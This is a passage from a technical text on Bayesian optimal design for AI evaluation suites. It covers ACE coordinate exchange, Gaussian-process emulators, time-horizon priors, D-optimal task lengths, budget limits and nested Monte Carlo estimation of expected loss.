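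Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, applied this to mathematics. (Their method is also called ACE, but it is unrelated to approximate coordinate exchange.) A language model divided the subject into 78 capabilities, such as factoring expressions, and wrote about 109 problems for each. The researchers embedded the capability descriptions, compressed each embedding to two dimensions and fitted a Gaussian process to the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini. They compared two rules for choosing the next capability to test. The first picked the one with the most uncertain score, and the second picked the one expected to reduce uncertainty most across all the remaining capabilities. The two rules reduced prediction error about equally fast, but the second reduced overall uncertainty faster.

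Similarity between questions can also be estimated from earlier results, without reading the questions. If the same AI models tend to fail two questions, a new model that fails one will probably fail the other. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, April 2026), a Google DeepMind project, builds a Gaussian process from the means and covariances of other models' results. It then picks the questions that most reduce uncertainty about the overall failure rate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks, it got within one percentage point of the full result with 8 to 65 times fewer questions than the competing methods.

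They also treated Gemini 2.5 Flash as a new model with no history, which is closer to a pre-release test. With 1% of the questions on each of nine benchmarks, the method's average error ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points, compared with 4.0 to 10.8 for random sampling. The method did much worse on new benchmarks, where it could use only embeddings. It still beat random sampling on six of the nine, but on DICES, a set of conversations with human safety ratings, its error was 26 points, compared with 10 for random sampling. Similar wording may be poor evidence of similar behaviour, particularly in safety tests.

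Even the results of other models can mislead. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that poorly matched source models could multiply the error by up to a hundred. They therefore group models by their scores on other benchmarks and use only those in the same group as the model under test. If the group has fewer than three members, they give no estimate. A new model has no scores to group it by, so in that case they used all the earlier models. An evaluator could first spend part of the budget on a cheap reference benchmark to find out which earlier models the new one resembles.

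ProEval treats a pass or failure as a number with normally distributed noise, which keeps the formulas simple. But ACE has to simulate results, and that model would produce some impossible ones, such as a score of −0.2 on a pass-or-fail question. Putting the Gaussian process inside the logistic function, so that *p* = *σ*(*f*(*x*)), avoids this. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tried a standard classifier of this general type, and it often gave worse estimates, with an error of 16.5 points on one reasoning benchmark, so the more realistic formula won't necessarily predict better.

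### Setting a prior from earlier models

The evaluator estimates the difficulties, discriminations and slopes from the results of earlier AI models, called calibration models. Those models also supply the prior. Krumdick and colleagues hold the item values fixed and give a new model's abilities a normal prior, with the mean and covariance of the abilities they estimated for the earlier models. This treats the new model as a random draw from the earlier ones. That is reasonable for an average model, but a new frontier model is likely to be better than nearly all of them.

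The trend is also getting faster. METR (2026) estimated that frontier horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

At that pace, a prior centred on the best model of a year ago is too low by a factor of about ten. With a slope of 0.7, tasks chosen to give that older model a 50% success rate would give the new one 91%. Each trial would then provide about a third of the intended information, which wastes most of the budget. A six-month-old prior would lose about 28% of the information. If an outdated prior is also narrow, it can harm the final decision more than the lost information does, because it pulls the posterior towards the wrong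 answer.

To correct for this, the evaluator can shift the prior along the trend:

log<sub>2</sub> *h*<sub>new</sub> = log<sub>2</sub> *h*<sub>old</sub> + (months between releases) / (doubling time in months)

If the developer's last model had a horizon of eight hours and the new one comes out six months later, a doubling time of 3.6 months centres the prior at about 25 hours, and a doubling time of seven months centres it at about 14 hours.

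The prior's width should reflect everything that could make the shifted centre wrong, and is easiest to measure in doublings. For example, an evaluator might judge that the standard deviation is 0.6 doublings for error in the old model's measured horizon, and 0.8 for uncertainty about the trend and about how far this developer's model departs from it. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation is 1.0 doublings. The 95% range for the new horizon is then roughly 6.5 to 99 hours.

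Errors in the human times may call for a wider prior. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. Adding this to the example raises the standard deviation to about 1.6 doublings and widens the range to roughly 3 to 210 hours.

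An error shared by all tasks cancels out of the response model, because the curve depends only on the ratio of horizon to task length. An evaluator who reuses METR's tasks can therefore leave out a term for it when predicting success rates. Evaluators should include the term if they write new tasks and have different people time them, or if their loss depends on a horizon in actual working hours.

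The same approach works on an IRT ability scale. The abilities from Nguyen and Fithian's model, once rescaled, nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, so ability has risen fairly steadily with release date. The evaluator can fit a line to the calibration models' abilities against release date and extend it to the new model's date.

The item values need a prior too, particularly for the hardest items. If every calibration model failed an item, the results show that it is hard but not how hard, and a stronger model may pass such items half the time. For a related reason, METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its older set of tasks. Fixing each difficulty at its best estimate would make these hard items look more informative than they are. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing new difficulties in each simulation from their posterior given the calibration results.

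For safety evaluations there may be no trend to extend. A new model could refuse harmful requests more or less often than the last one, depending on how its developer trained it. Without further information, an evaluator should probably keep the prior centred on the last model's rate and widen it in both directions.

### Checks before the search

A search can take a long time and will return a design even if the response model is badly wrong, so it makes sense to check the model first.

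An evaluator can start by simulating results from the prior and seeing whether they look plausible. This often shows that a prior that seemed cautious is in fact a strong assumption. Suppose the evaluator knows little about a model's ability and sets a standard deviation of 10 on the one-parameter scale. On an item of average difficulty, 77% of the simulated models then succeed less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. This prior would make most single items look almost useless. A standard deviation of 1.5 puts only 5% of the simulated models at those extremes.

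The next check is to leave out some calibration models, fit the response model to the rest, and predict the missing models' results. Krumdick and colleagues did this 20 times, each time fitting to 55 models and predicting the other ten. Nguyen and Fithian left out whole families of related tasks. This is stricter than leaving out single tasks, because a close relative in the fitted data would make prediction too easy. They scored the predictions partly by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, where lower is better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The stated uncertainty also matters for the design, so about nine in ten of the missing models' total scores should fall within their predicted 90% intervals.

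Leaving out models at random is a poor test of how quickly the prior goes out of date, because the remaining models include some that are just as new. The evaluator should also refit without the newest models, shift and widen the prior using only what was known before their release, and predict their results. METR's figures allow a rough version of this check. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Twenty months of growth at the seven-month doubling time would have taken it to about seven hours, but the reported figure for November 2026 was up to 27 hours, which is nearly two doublings higher. Some of that difference may come from the change of tasks. Even so, if the evaluator's prior had a standard deviation of half a doubling, the reported figure would have been almost four standard deviations above the prediction.

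If the newest models keep falling outside the predicted range on the same side, the shift is too small. If they fall outside it on both sides, the prior is too narrow. If two response models pass the checks about equally well, the evaluator can compare designs under both, as with uncertain losses.

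## Describing a test suite as a list of adjustable settings

ACE searches by changing numbers in a table. Overstall and Woods give the table one row for each run of the experiment and one column for each variable the experimenter controls. In an AI evaluation, each row would be a trial and the columns would be its settings, such as task length and the number of tokens allowed.

Repeated attempts at an item appear as identical rows. Alternatively, the evaluator can give each item one row and add a column for the number of attempts. This shortens the table, but the total number of attempts can then change during the search, so the evaluator has to limit it.

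The evaluator can describe a suite with far fewer settings by accepting a somewhat worse design. For the timing of blood samples, Overstall and Woods tried a scheme in which two numbers set the shape of a distribution, which then determines all the sampling times. Choosing each sampling time freely improved the expected information gain by up to 5%. For a suite with hundreds of task lengths, a loss of that size might be acceptable because the evaluator would search over two numbers instead of hundreds.

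### Settings with and without an order

Drug doses and sampling times are numbers, and so are some of the settings of an AI evaluation. Others are only names.

| Setting | Type | How to search it |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, estimated difficulty | Continuous, with gaps where no task exists | Emulator, then the nearest available task |
| Token allowance | Continuous | Emulator, probably on a logarithmic scale |
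| Turns in a conversation, attempts at an item | Whole numbers | Emulator with rounding, or every value if there are few |
| Benchmark, tool set | Unordered, few options | Direct comparison of all the options |
| Item | Unordered, many options | Shortlist, exchange of whole trials, or ordering by difficulty |

An emulator relies on neighbouring values leading to similar losses, as task lengths of four, five and six hours probably would.

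Benchmarks have no natural order, so if an evaluator numbered twelve of them from 1 to 12, benchmark 5 would count as more like benchmark 6 than benchmark 12 only because of its place in the list. Smoothing along the list would mix the estimate for a useful benchmark with those for useless ones beside it. If the fitted correlation between adjacent benchmarks fell to zero, the emulator would stop mixing their estimates, but it couldn't predict anything about a benchmark that the evaluator had not simulated.

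With twelve benchmarks, the evaluator can simulate the expected loss for each one, which takes fewer simulations than the twenty or so needed for a curve. With 5,000 items, simulating every one is slow, and noise becomes a bigger problem. Even if all the items were equally good, the lowest of 5,000 noisy estimates would typically be about 3.7 standard errors below the true value. The evaluator can guard against choosing an item that was just lucky by running a new simulation of the item with the lowest estimate.

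Another option is to exchange whole trials. ACE's second phase already does this by adding a copy of the most useful existing trial and then removing the least useful one. Overstall and Woods included this phase to merge the clusters of nearly identical trials that the first phase tends to leave. In a drug-sampling example with 18 samples, Overstall and colleagues found that it improved the design's efficiency by about 3%. For an AI evaluation, the new trial could instead come from a list of complete candidates, in which each benchmark already has a suitable tool set and token allowance.

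The evaluator can also order unordered items by replacing each item's name with its estimated difficulty. The emulator then works as before, and the evaluator uses the item closest to the recommended difficulty. This is only safe if the loss depends on the item mainly through its difficulty. Two equally difficult hacking tasks might test different skills, in which case the evaluator should order the items separately for each skill. The evaluator could also use embedding distances to decide which items are similar, but these distances sometimes predict behaviour poorly.

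Numerical settings need limits, particularly when there are several of them. Atkinson and Woods (2015) point out in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* that in a logistic model with two variables, a change in one variable can cancel the effect of a change in the other, so the chance of success can stay at 50% however extreme both become. This would probably happen if a task were made longer and its token allowance larger. Without limits, the search could keep increasing both and select trials that nobody could run.

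### An example with task lengths

Suppose an evaluator wants to fit a time-horizon curve to a new model. Assume the horizon is 27 hours, the longest METR has reported, and the logistic slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length. Assume also that every trial costs the same and, for now, that tasks of any length are available.

The curve has two unknown parameters, the horizon and the slope, so the Fisher information is a two-by-two matrix. D-optimality selects the design that gives this matrix the largest determinant. With many trials, the joint confidence region for the two parameters is roughly an ellipse whose area is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so a D-optimal design makes the ellipse as small as possible.

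Consider a design with half its trials on an easier task length, where the log-odds of success are *c*, and half on a harder one, where they are −*c*. If *p* = *σ*(*c*), the determinant is proportional to

(*c* *p*(1 − *p*))<sup>2</sup>

The factor *c* raises the determinant for lengths far from the horizon, because widely separated points give a better estimate of how steep the curve is. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) raises it for lengths near the horizon, where results are hardest to predict. Setting the derivative to zero gives *c* tanh(*c*/2) = 1, so *c* is about 1.543. Atkinson and Woods report this design, with success rates of 82.4% and 17.6%, and confirm that no other arrangement has a larger determinant.

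Dividing 1.543 by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.57 doublings, a factor of about 5.9, so the D-optimal task lengths are about 4.5 hours and 160 hours. The exact lengths aren't critical. Tasks of 6.4 and 114 hours, each half a doubling closer to the horizon, would be about 97% as efficient, so 97 trials of the best design would give as much information as 100 of this one.

With 100 independent trials, the D-optimal design estimates the horizon with a standard error of 0.44 doublings and the slope with a standard error of 0.10. If the slope were known, running all 100 trials on 27-hour tasks would reduce the horizon's standard error to 0.33 doublings, but those trials couldn't be used to measure how success changes with task length. An evaluator whose release decision depends only on the horizon should therefore choose a design using a loss function for that decision, rather than assume the D-optimal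 design is best.

Choosing a D-optimal design also approximately maximizes expected information gain, and the approximation improves as the number of trials grows. Overstall and Woods tested the approximation on pass-or-fail experiments with 6 to 48 runs. In the smaller experiments, designs found by simulating the information gain directly achieved up to 20% more information gain than D-optimal designs.

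### When the horizon and slope are uncertain

The calculation above treats the horizon and slope as known, although the evaluation is meant to estimate them. Atkinson and Woods show that a wrong slope can make the design much less efficient. If the true slope is twice the assumed one, the model succeeds on about 96% of the 4.5-hour tasks and 4% of the 160-hour tasks, and the design's efficiency falls to 58%. The efficiency is 6% if the true slope is four times the assumed one, and 75% if it is half. An error in the horizon can be less harmful. If the true horizon is four times the assumed 27 hours, the efficiency is still 81%.

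To allow for this uncertainty, the evaluator can maximise the average logarithm of the determinant over the prior. Uncertainty about the horizon moves the two lengths apart, to about 4 and 180 hours when the standard deviation is 1.6 doublings, as in the earlier example that allowed for errors in the human times. Uncertainty about the slope moves them closer together, to about 7 and 100 hours if the horizon is known and the slope is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.2.

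As the prior becomes wider, the optimal design may need more than two task lengths. Here, a third group of 27-hour tasks becomes worthwhile when the standard deviation of the horizon is only slightly above 1.6 doublings.

A third length is still worth including because, as Atkinson and Woods note, a design with only as many settings as parameters provides no way to check the model. Some logistic curve will fit two success rates exactly, even if the true relationship is quite different. Moving a fifth of the trials to 27-hour tasks keeps 96% of the efficiency and gives the evaluator a chance to see whether the curve has the wrong shape.

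Before using ACE on a large suite, an evaluator could also test the software on this example by giving it the two-parameter problem with known values and checking that it finds tasks of about 4.5 and 160 hours.

### When no 160-hour tasks exist

A 160-hour task would take a person four weeks of full-time work, and the evaluator may have nothing that long. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (Yang and Stufken, 2009) proves that two settings are still enough for a logistic curve when the range is restricted. If the longest available task is too short for the ideal design, the D-optimal design uses that task length and a second, much shorter one. The next table gives the best pairs for the example.

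| Longest task available | Best two lengths | Success rates | Trials needed to match 100 unrestricted trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours or more | 4.5 and 160 hours | 82% and 18% | 100 |
| 80 hours | 3.3 and 80 hours | 86% and 28% | 104 |
| 40 hours | 2.2 and 40 hours | 90% and 42% | 119 |
| 16 hours | 1.2 and 16 hours | 94% and 61% | 168 |

The shorter task gets easier as the limit falls, because measuring the slope requires some distance between the two lengths. Tasks of 80 hours work almost as well as the ideal 160-hour ones, so an evaluator with nothing over 16 hours would gain most of the benefit by commissioning 80-hour tasks. With a 16-hour limit, both lengths are also below the horizon, and the estimate depends on the curve keeping its assumed shape beyond the longest test.

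### Keeping within the budget

When every trial costs the same, the budget fixes the number of rows. Changing a setting doesn't affect the total cost, so coordinate exchange works without modification.

Long tasks usually cost more, though. Suppose an attempt at a 4.5-hour task costs $20, an attempt at a 160-hour task costs $180, and the budget is $10,000. Fifty attempts at each length use the whole budget. If the search replaces one attempt at a short task with an attempt at a long one, the suite is $160 over budget.

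The even split is also no longer the best design. For these two lengths, the determinant is proportional to the number of short attempts multiplied by the number of long ones. At a fixed cost, this product is largest when half the money goes to each length. The evaluator can buy 248 short attempts and 28 long ones for $10,000. This raises the product from 2,500 to 6,944, the same improvement as increasing the even split's budget by 67%.

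A search that changes one trial at a time gets stuck at the even split. Replacing one long attempt with one short attempt gives 51 × 49 = 2,499, slightly worse than the even split's 2,500, so the search rejects the change even though it saves $160. Replacing one long attempt with nine short ones costs the same as the even split and gives 59 × 49 = 2,891, but the search can only find this improvement if it changes those trials together. To make room for the extra attempts, the evaluator can include spare rows in the table and allow "not run" as a setting.

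The simplest way to prevent overspending is to restrict the allowed values. The acebayes package lets the user supply a function that returns the values a coordinate may take, given the rest of the design. Overstall and colleagues use it to keep blood samples at least 15 minutes apart. An evaluator could use it to limit costs, so that if the other trials cost $9,700 of a $10,000 budget, the current one may cost no more than $300. However, this restriction doesn't help the search escape the even split.

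Including cost in the loss does help, because saving $160 then lowers the loss. Overstall and colleagues demonstrate this approach with ten sensors in a square region, where a sensor costs more the further it is from one corner. The utility is the number of accurate predictions at 100 locations, minus the total cost of the sensors. Starting from a random design, ACE reduced the cost from 6.7 to 3.1 with almost no loss of accuracy.

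The evaluator must then decide how much loss each dollar is worth. If there is no natural value, the evaluator can gradually raise the loss assigned to each dollar until the suite fits the budget. This may leave some money unspent, which a final round of exchanges can use.

### Other ways for single changes to get stuck

This problem can also arise when it takes several trials to change a decision. In the hacking example, one or two trials could not change the decision, but three could. If the search starts with an empty suite and each trial has a price, adding one trial raises the expected loss, so the search stops before it reaches three. Starting from a full suite and removing trials avoids getting stuck this way.

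Settings can also depend on one another. Suppose a two-hour task has a token allowance that is just large enough for it. If only the task changed, to one that takes 30 hours, the model would almost certainly fail because it would run out of tokens. Increasing only the allowance would help little, because the model already has enough tokens for the shorter task. Changing both settings might produce a much more informative trial, but the search would reject either change by itself.

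Overstall and Woods suggest redefining the coordinates to remove such dependencies, which pilot runs of the algorithm can help identify. Here, the evaluator could set the number of tokens per hour of task length, so a longer task automatically gets a larger allowance.

Another remedy is to repeat the search from several starting designs and keep the best result, though the gain varies. In a pass-or-fail example with six runs and four variables, Overstall and colleagues found that the best of ten searches was about 18% more efficient than the first. In a drug-sampling example, the difference was only 0.5%.

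### Choosing which models to test

The closest published example of optimal design under a hard evaluation budget chooses which AI models to evaluate, rather than which tests to run. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect to reach on a benchmark with a given amount of training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve, which they call a capability boundary, to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. Thousands of models were available, so they looked for a subset within the evaluation budget that would give nearly the same curve.

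They assumed that the cost of evaluating a model is proportional to its number of parameters. Their main criterion was I-optimality, which minimises the average variance of the predicted curve, whereas D-optimality concerns how precisely the curve's parameters are estimated. They also rewarded subsets of models that covered the whole range of compute. Their algorithm started with a few models at the extremes and near the middle of the curve, then repeatedly added the model that gave the greatest improvement per unit of cost, as long as it fitted the remaining budget.

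Zhang and colleagues then used the resulting curves to predict the scores of models from the following period. With about 20% of the full evaluation budget, the predictions were nearly as good as those based on all the models. On the benchmarks GPQA and MUSR, 5% was enough. These results compare the method with testing every model, so they do not by themselves show how much better it is than spending the same budget on models chosen at random.

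Unlike ACE, the method calculates the information from a single initial guess at the curve, without averaging over a prior, and adds models one by one without going back to exchange them. Its rule for unequal costs could still be useful for choosing tests, since an evaluator could add whichever trial reduces the expected loss most per dollar. But the rule can fail at the first step with a decision loss, and in the hacking example the evaluator would have to consider adding trials in groups of three.

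## Estimating the expected loss and smoothing it with a Gaussian process

ACE changes a setting when the change appears to lower the expected loss, so a program has to estimate that loss thousands of times during a search. In the two-test example, a five-row table was enough to calculate the loss exactly, but a realistic suite usually has no such table or formula.

### Why there is no formula

After seeing results *y*, the evaluator's posterior is *p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*) *p*(*θ*) / *p*(*y* | *s*). The denominator is the probability of those results averaged over the prior:

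*p*(*y* | *s*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*) *p*(*θ*) d*θ*

If the trials are independent, *p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*) is a product with one factor per trial, which is *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)) for a success and 1 − *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)) for a failure. With a normal prior on ability, the integral generally has no closed form, even for a single trial.

Each pattern of results also has its own posterior to compute. The one-parameter model with known difficulties requires fewer, because the posterior depends only on the total number of successes, and a hundred trials have only 101 possible totals. But if the items differ in discrimination, a success on one item is stronger evidence than a success on another, and there can be as many posteriors as patterns, about 10<sup>30</sup>.

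### Simulation inside simulation

The usual solution is nested Monte Carlo, which uses one simulation inside another. For information gain, Bayes's rule turns log *p*(*θ* | *y*, *s*) − log *p*(*θ*) into log *p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*) − log *p*(*y* | *s*), which is easier to compute. The program then works as follows:

1. Draw a value of *θ* from the prior, and draw results *y* that a model with that *θ* might produce on the suite.
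2. Calculate log *p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*) from the response model.
3. Take *M* other values from the prior, calculate the probability of the same results *y* under each, and average these probabilities to estimate *p*(*y* | *s*).
4. Subtract the logarithm of that average from the figure in step 2.
5. Repeat for *N* simulated sets of results and average the answers.

As a formula, with *θ*′ for the values drawn in step 3, the estimate is

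(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [ log *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>, *s*) − log( (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *θ*′<sub>*j*</sub>, *s*) ) ]

The *N* pairs of parameters and results are the outer sample, and the *M* values are the inner sample.

Squared error needs the posterior mean instead. The program weights each inner value by how well it explains the results:

*w*<sub>*j*</sub> = *p*(*y* | *θ*′<sub>*j*</sub>, *s*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*(*y* | *θ*′<sub>*k*</sub>, *s*)

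The estimated posterior mean is Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*θ*′<sub>*j*</sub>, and the program records the squared difference between this and the *θ* that produced the results. Suppose the inner sample were three abilities, −1, 0 and 1, and the simulated result one success on an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The probabilities of that result at the three abilities are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, so the estimated posterior mean is 0.31.

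### The bias from the inner sample

A finite inner sample makes the estimate wrong on average, as the hacking example shows. The probability of three failures there is 0.75 × 0.729 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.578, and its natural logarithm is −0.548. With an inner sample of four, the estimated probability is right on average, but its logarithm averages −0.579, because underestimating the probability lowers the logarithm by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. For this result, the program therefore overstates the information gain by 0.031 on average. With an inner sample of 1,000, the average error is about 0.0001.

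The bias is of order 1/*M*, so doubling the inner sample roughly halves it. The same is true for squared error, where errors in the posterior mean inflate the estimated loss.

Huan and colleagues warn that the bias also varies from design to design. In an example with four unknown parameters, it was largest where the data were most informative, which made the true optimum hard to locate. An informative suite narrows the posterior, so fewer of the inner values explain the results well. Suppose an ability has a prior standard deviation of 1.5 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.2, and both distributions have the same mean. About 210 of 1,000 inner values then fall within two posterior standard deviations of that mean. With four separate abilities, each measured that precisely, only about two of the 1,000 fall within that range on all four.

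A larger outer sample reduces noise and a larger inner sample reduces bias, so a fixed amount of computing has to be divided between them. Huan and colleagues report that the best inner sample size grows roughly as the square root of the outer sample size. Even with this split, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for ordinary Monte Carlo. Overstall and Woods make the two samples the same size, which devotes more of the computing to reducing bias than this rule suggests. That seems sensible for ACE, because the emulator can smooth out noise but not bias.

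More refined methods concentrate the inner sample where the posterior is likely to be, or combine inner samples of several sizes. Combining sizes can restore the ordinary Monte Carlo rate, at which halving the error takes four times the computation. If a single ability is the only unknown, the evaluator can calculate the posterior on a grid of about a hundred ability values instead of drawing random inner values.

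### Noise in a decision loss

The same nested scheme works for a decision loss. The program uses the weights to estimate the posterior expected loss of each action, picks the action with the lowest, and records that action's loss under the *θ* that produced the results. *Bayesian optimal design for ordinary differential equation models* (Overstall, Woods and Parker, 2015) uses this kind of calculation with a loss of 1 for choosing the wrong model and 0 for choosing the right one.

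Severe but uncommon mistakes make the recorded losses very noisy. In the two-test example, with a loss of 5 for an unsafe release, one run of B was better than two runs of A by only 0.008. With 20,000 simulated results for each suite, the standard error of the difference is 0.014, so the simulation could easily rank them in the wrong order.

The program can remove most of this noise by recording the posterior expected loss of the chosen action instead of its loss for the one simulated model. In the example, this reduces the standard error to 0.0006, and the same 20,000 results then separate the suites clearly. The method works best when the posterior is exact, as it is with two kinds of model. If the posterior comes from a small inner sample, the lowest estimated loss tends to be too low, because the program is more likely to choose an action whose loss is underestimated.

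### The emulator

The program can now compute a noisy estimate of the expected loss for any suite. To adjust one coordinate, it divides that coordinate's allowed range into *Q* equal intervals, picks a random point in each and estimates the expected loss there. Overstall and Woods use *Q* = 20, which is double a common rule of thumb.

Let *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*Q*</sub> be the points and *L*<sub>1</sub>, …, *L*<sub>*Q*</sub> the estimated losses, with mean *m* and standard deviation *v*. The program first standardises the losses:

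*z*<sub>*k*</sub> = (*L*<sub>*k*</sub> − *m*) / *v*

The correlation between the standardised losses at two settings follows the rule used earlier for test scores, written here as exp(−*ρ*(*x* − *x*′)<sup>2</sup>). A large *ρ* allows a wiggly curve, and a small one makes it nearly flat or gently bending. The program puts the correlations between the *Q* points into a matrix **A**, with entries

*A*<sub>*jk*</sub> = exp(−*ρ*(*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *x*<sub>*k*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>), plus *η* if *j* = *k*

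The extra term *η* is called the nugget, and it represents the variance of the simulation noise relative to that of the underlying curve. To predict the loss at a new setting *x*, the program computes the vector **a**(*x*) of correlations between *x* and the *Q* points, whose entries are exp(−*ρ*(*x* − *x*<sub>*k*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>). The emulator is the predictive mean:

*L̂*(*x*) = *m* + *v* **a**(*x*)<sup>T</sup> **A**<sup>−1</sup> **z**

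Each prediction is a weighted combination of the 20 estimates. The program chooses *ρ* and *η* by maximum likelihood, meaning it picks the values under which the 20 estimates are most probable. It then evaluates the curve at 10,000 settings and proposes the one with the lowest predicted loss. These predictions take very little time because they require no simulation.

Without the nugget (*η* = 0), the curve would pass through every noisy estimate. Suppose two neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.9 and standardised losses of 1.0 and −0.4, and the other points are too far away to matter. With *η* = 0.5, the curve predicts 0.35 at the first point and 0.12 at the second, because most of the gap between such close neighbours is probably noise.

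A nugget estimated from only 20 points can be badly wrong. Overstall and Woods show this with a one-coordinate problem whose best setting is known to be 1, using only two random draws at each point to make the losses very noisy. One set of 20 points led to the correct setting. With another set, the estimated nugget was too small, so the curve fitted the noise closely and its best point was at −1. ACE therefore tests every proposal with a fresh simulation that does not use the emulator.

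With a decision loss, the expected loss can also be completely flat along a coordinate, if no value of that coordinate can change the decision. The 20 estimates then differ only by noise, but standardising them gives them the same spread as a real effect, so the fitted curve may have a convincing minimum caused only by noise. A program can detect this by comparing the spread of the 20 estimates with their standard errors.

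### Why one coordinate at a time

A Gaussian process can handle several inputs, so in principle one emulator could cover the whole suite. *An approach for finding fully Bayesian optimal designs using normal-based approximations* (Overstall, McGree and Drovandi, 2016) lists earlier studies that smoothed all the coordinates together. The largest had nine coordinates, whereas a suite of 50 trials with four settings each has 200.

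An emulator predicts the expected loss of a suite from the results for similar suites, and in 200 dimensions there are hardly any. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, two random suites are on average about 5.8 apart, and 95% of pairs are between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, so almost every simulated suite is about equally far from all the others. Simulating enough suites to fill the gaps is impossible, because trying just two values of each coordinate in every combination would take about 10<sup>60</sup> suites. An ordinary emulator would also treat each ordering of the trials as a different point and have to learn about it separately, even though shuffling the rows of the table leaves the suite unchanged.

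Twenty points along a single coordinate are close together, so it is easy to fit a curve to them. At 20 points each, a full pass through 200 coordinates takes 4,000 estimates of the loss, and this total grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates.

### How much computing it takes

The work can be counted in likelihood terms, each of which is one evaluation of *p*(*y* | *θ*, *s*) for one simulated set of results and one inner value. Overstall and Woods use samples of 1,000 by 1,000 to build the emulator and 20,000 by 20,000 to check a proposal. The count below is for the 200-coordinate suite and assumes 20 passes, which they found sufficient in their examples.

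| Step | Likelihood terms |
|---|---|
| One estimate of the expected loss | 1 million |
| Twenty estimates along one coordinate | 20 million |
| Checking one proposal against the current suite | 800 million |
| One pass through 200 coordinates | 164 billion |
| Twenty passes | 3.3 trillion |

The check takes 40 times as much computing as the curve, so an evaluator who needs to save time should try to reduce the check first. The evaluator could, for example, start with a smaller check and enlarge it only when the two suites are close.

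Computing these terms requires no calls to an AI model. For a suite of 50 trials, each term is the product of 50 success probabilities from the response model. If a processor core can evaluate 100 million terms a second, the 20 passes take about nine hours. Repeating the search from 20 starting designs, as Overstall and Woods do, takes about 180 core-hours, or about $9 at an assumed price of five cents per core-hour. That is about the cost of five agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which averaged $1.84 each.

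Real programs may be much slower than assumed here. With the default settings of the acebayes package, Overstall and colleagues found a 12-run design in 33 seconds, but the loss in that example needed no inner sample. The nested samples above would have required nearly 14,000 times as many terms for each coordinate. For complex problems, they recommend writing the loss in a fast language such as C++ and using a computing cluster. Even if the program were a hundred times slower, the search would cost about $900, the same as five attempts at the $180 tasks in the earlier budget example.

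The count also assumes a response model that is quick to compute. Overstall, Woods and Parker planned experiments on how amino acids cross cell membranes in the human placenta, and had to solve differential equations for each set of parameters. A program that reuses the same inner values for every simulated result needs only *N* + *M* solutions for one estimate, or 2,000 with samples of 1,000 each, though it still has to calculate a million likelihood terms. An evaluator with a complex response model could do the same.

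### A cheaper approximation

With enough data, the posterior is usually close to a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix *I*(*θ*; *s*). The uncertainty in a normal distribution depends only on the determinant of its covariance, so the expected information gain is approximately

½ ∫ log |*I*(*θ*; *s*)| *p*(*θ*) d*θ* + constant

The constant is the same for every suite. The formula no longer contains the results *y*, so the program doesn't need to simulate results or calculate posteriors. It only has to average the log determinant over the prior, as in the time-horizon example. Statisticians call this criterion pseudo-Bayesian because it uses the prior but not the actual posteriors.

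When a model has only a few parameters, the acebayes package computes the average with a fixed set of several hundred weighted points. Evaluating twenty values of a coordinate therefore takes around 10,000 calculations of the information, compared with 20 million likelihood terms. This average has no random noise, so the program can check a proposal by comparing two numbers.

For squared error, the corresponding criterion averages the inverse of the information, or the trace of the inverse information matrix when there are several parameters. This average can be far too large if the suite provides little information about some models that the prior allows. For example, six items with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 provide an information of only 0.04 about a model with ability 5. This implies a variance of 25, which is far too large if the prior variance is 2.25. Adding the prior's precision,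 1/2.25, to the information reduces the variance to about 2.1. Huan and colleagues describe the same correction for the log-determinant criterion.

How much data the approximation requires depends on the problem. In a pass-or-fail experiment with five parameters, Overstall, McGree and Drovandi found that it made a negligible difference to the information gain once there were more than about 40 runs. Woods and colleagues found that it worked well for a counting experiment with only six runs, because counts are closer to normally distributed than single passes and failures.

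For AI evaluations, whether the posterior is close to normal probably depends more on the mix of successes and failures than on the number of trials. A capability suite with a hundred trials near the model's level should usually give a nearly normal posterior for a single ability, but a safety test with 300 trials may not. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance of seeing no failures, which gives only an upper limit on the rate and leaves the posterior lopsided. The normal approximation is also unsuitable when the prior has separate peaks, such as one for weak models and another for strong ones, and the tests may not show which peak the model belongs to.

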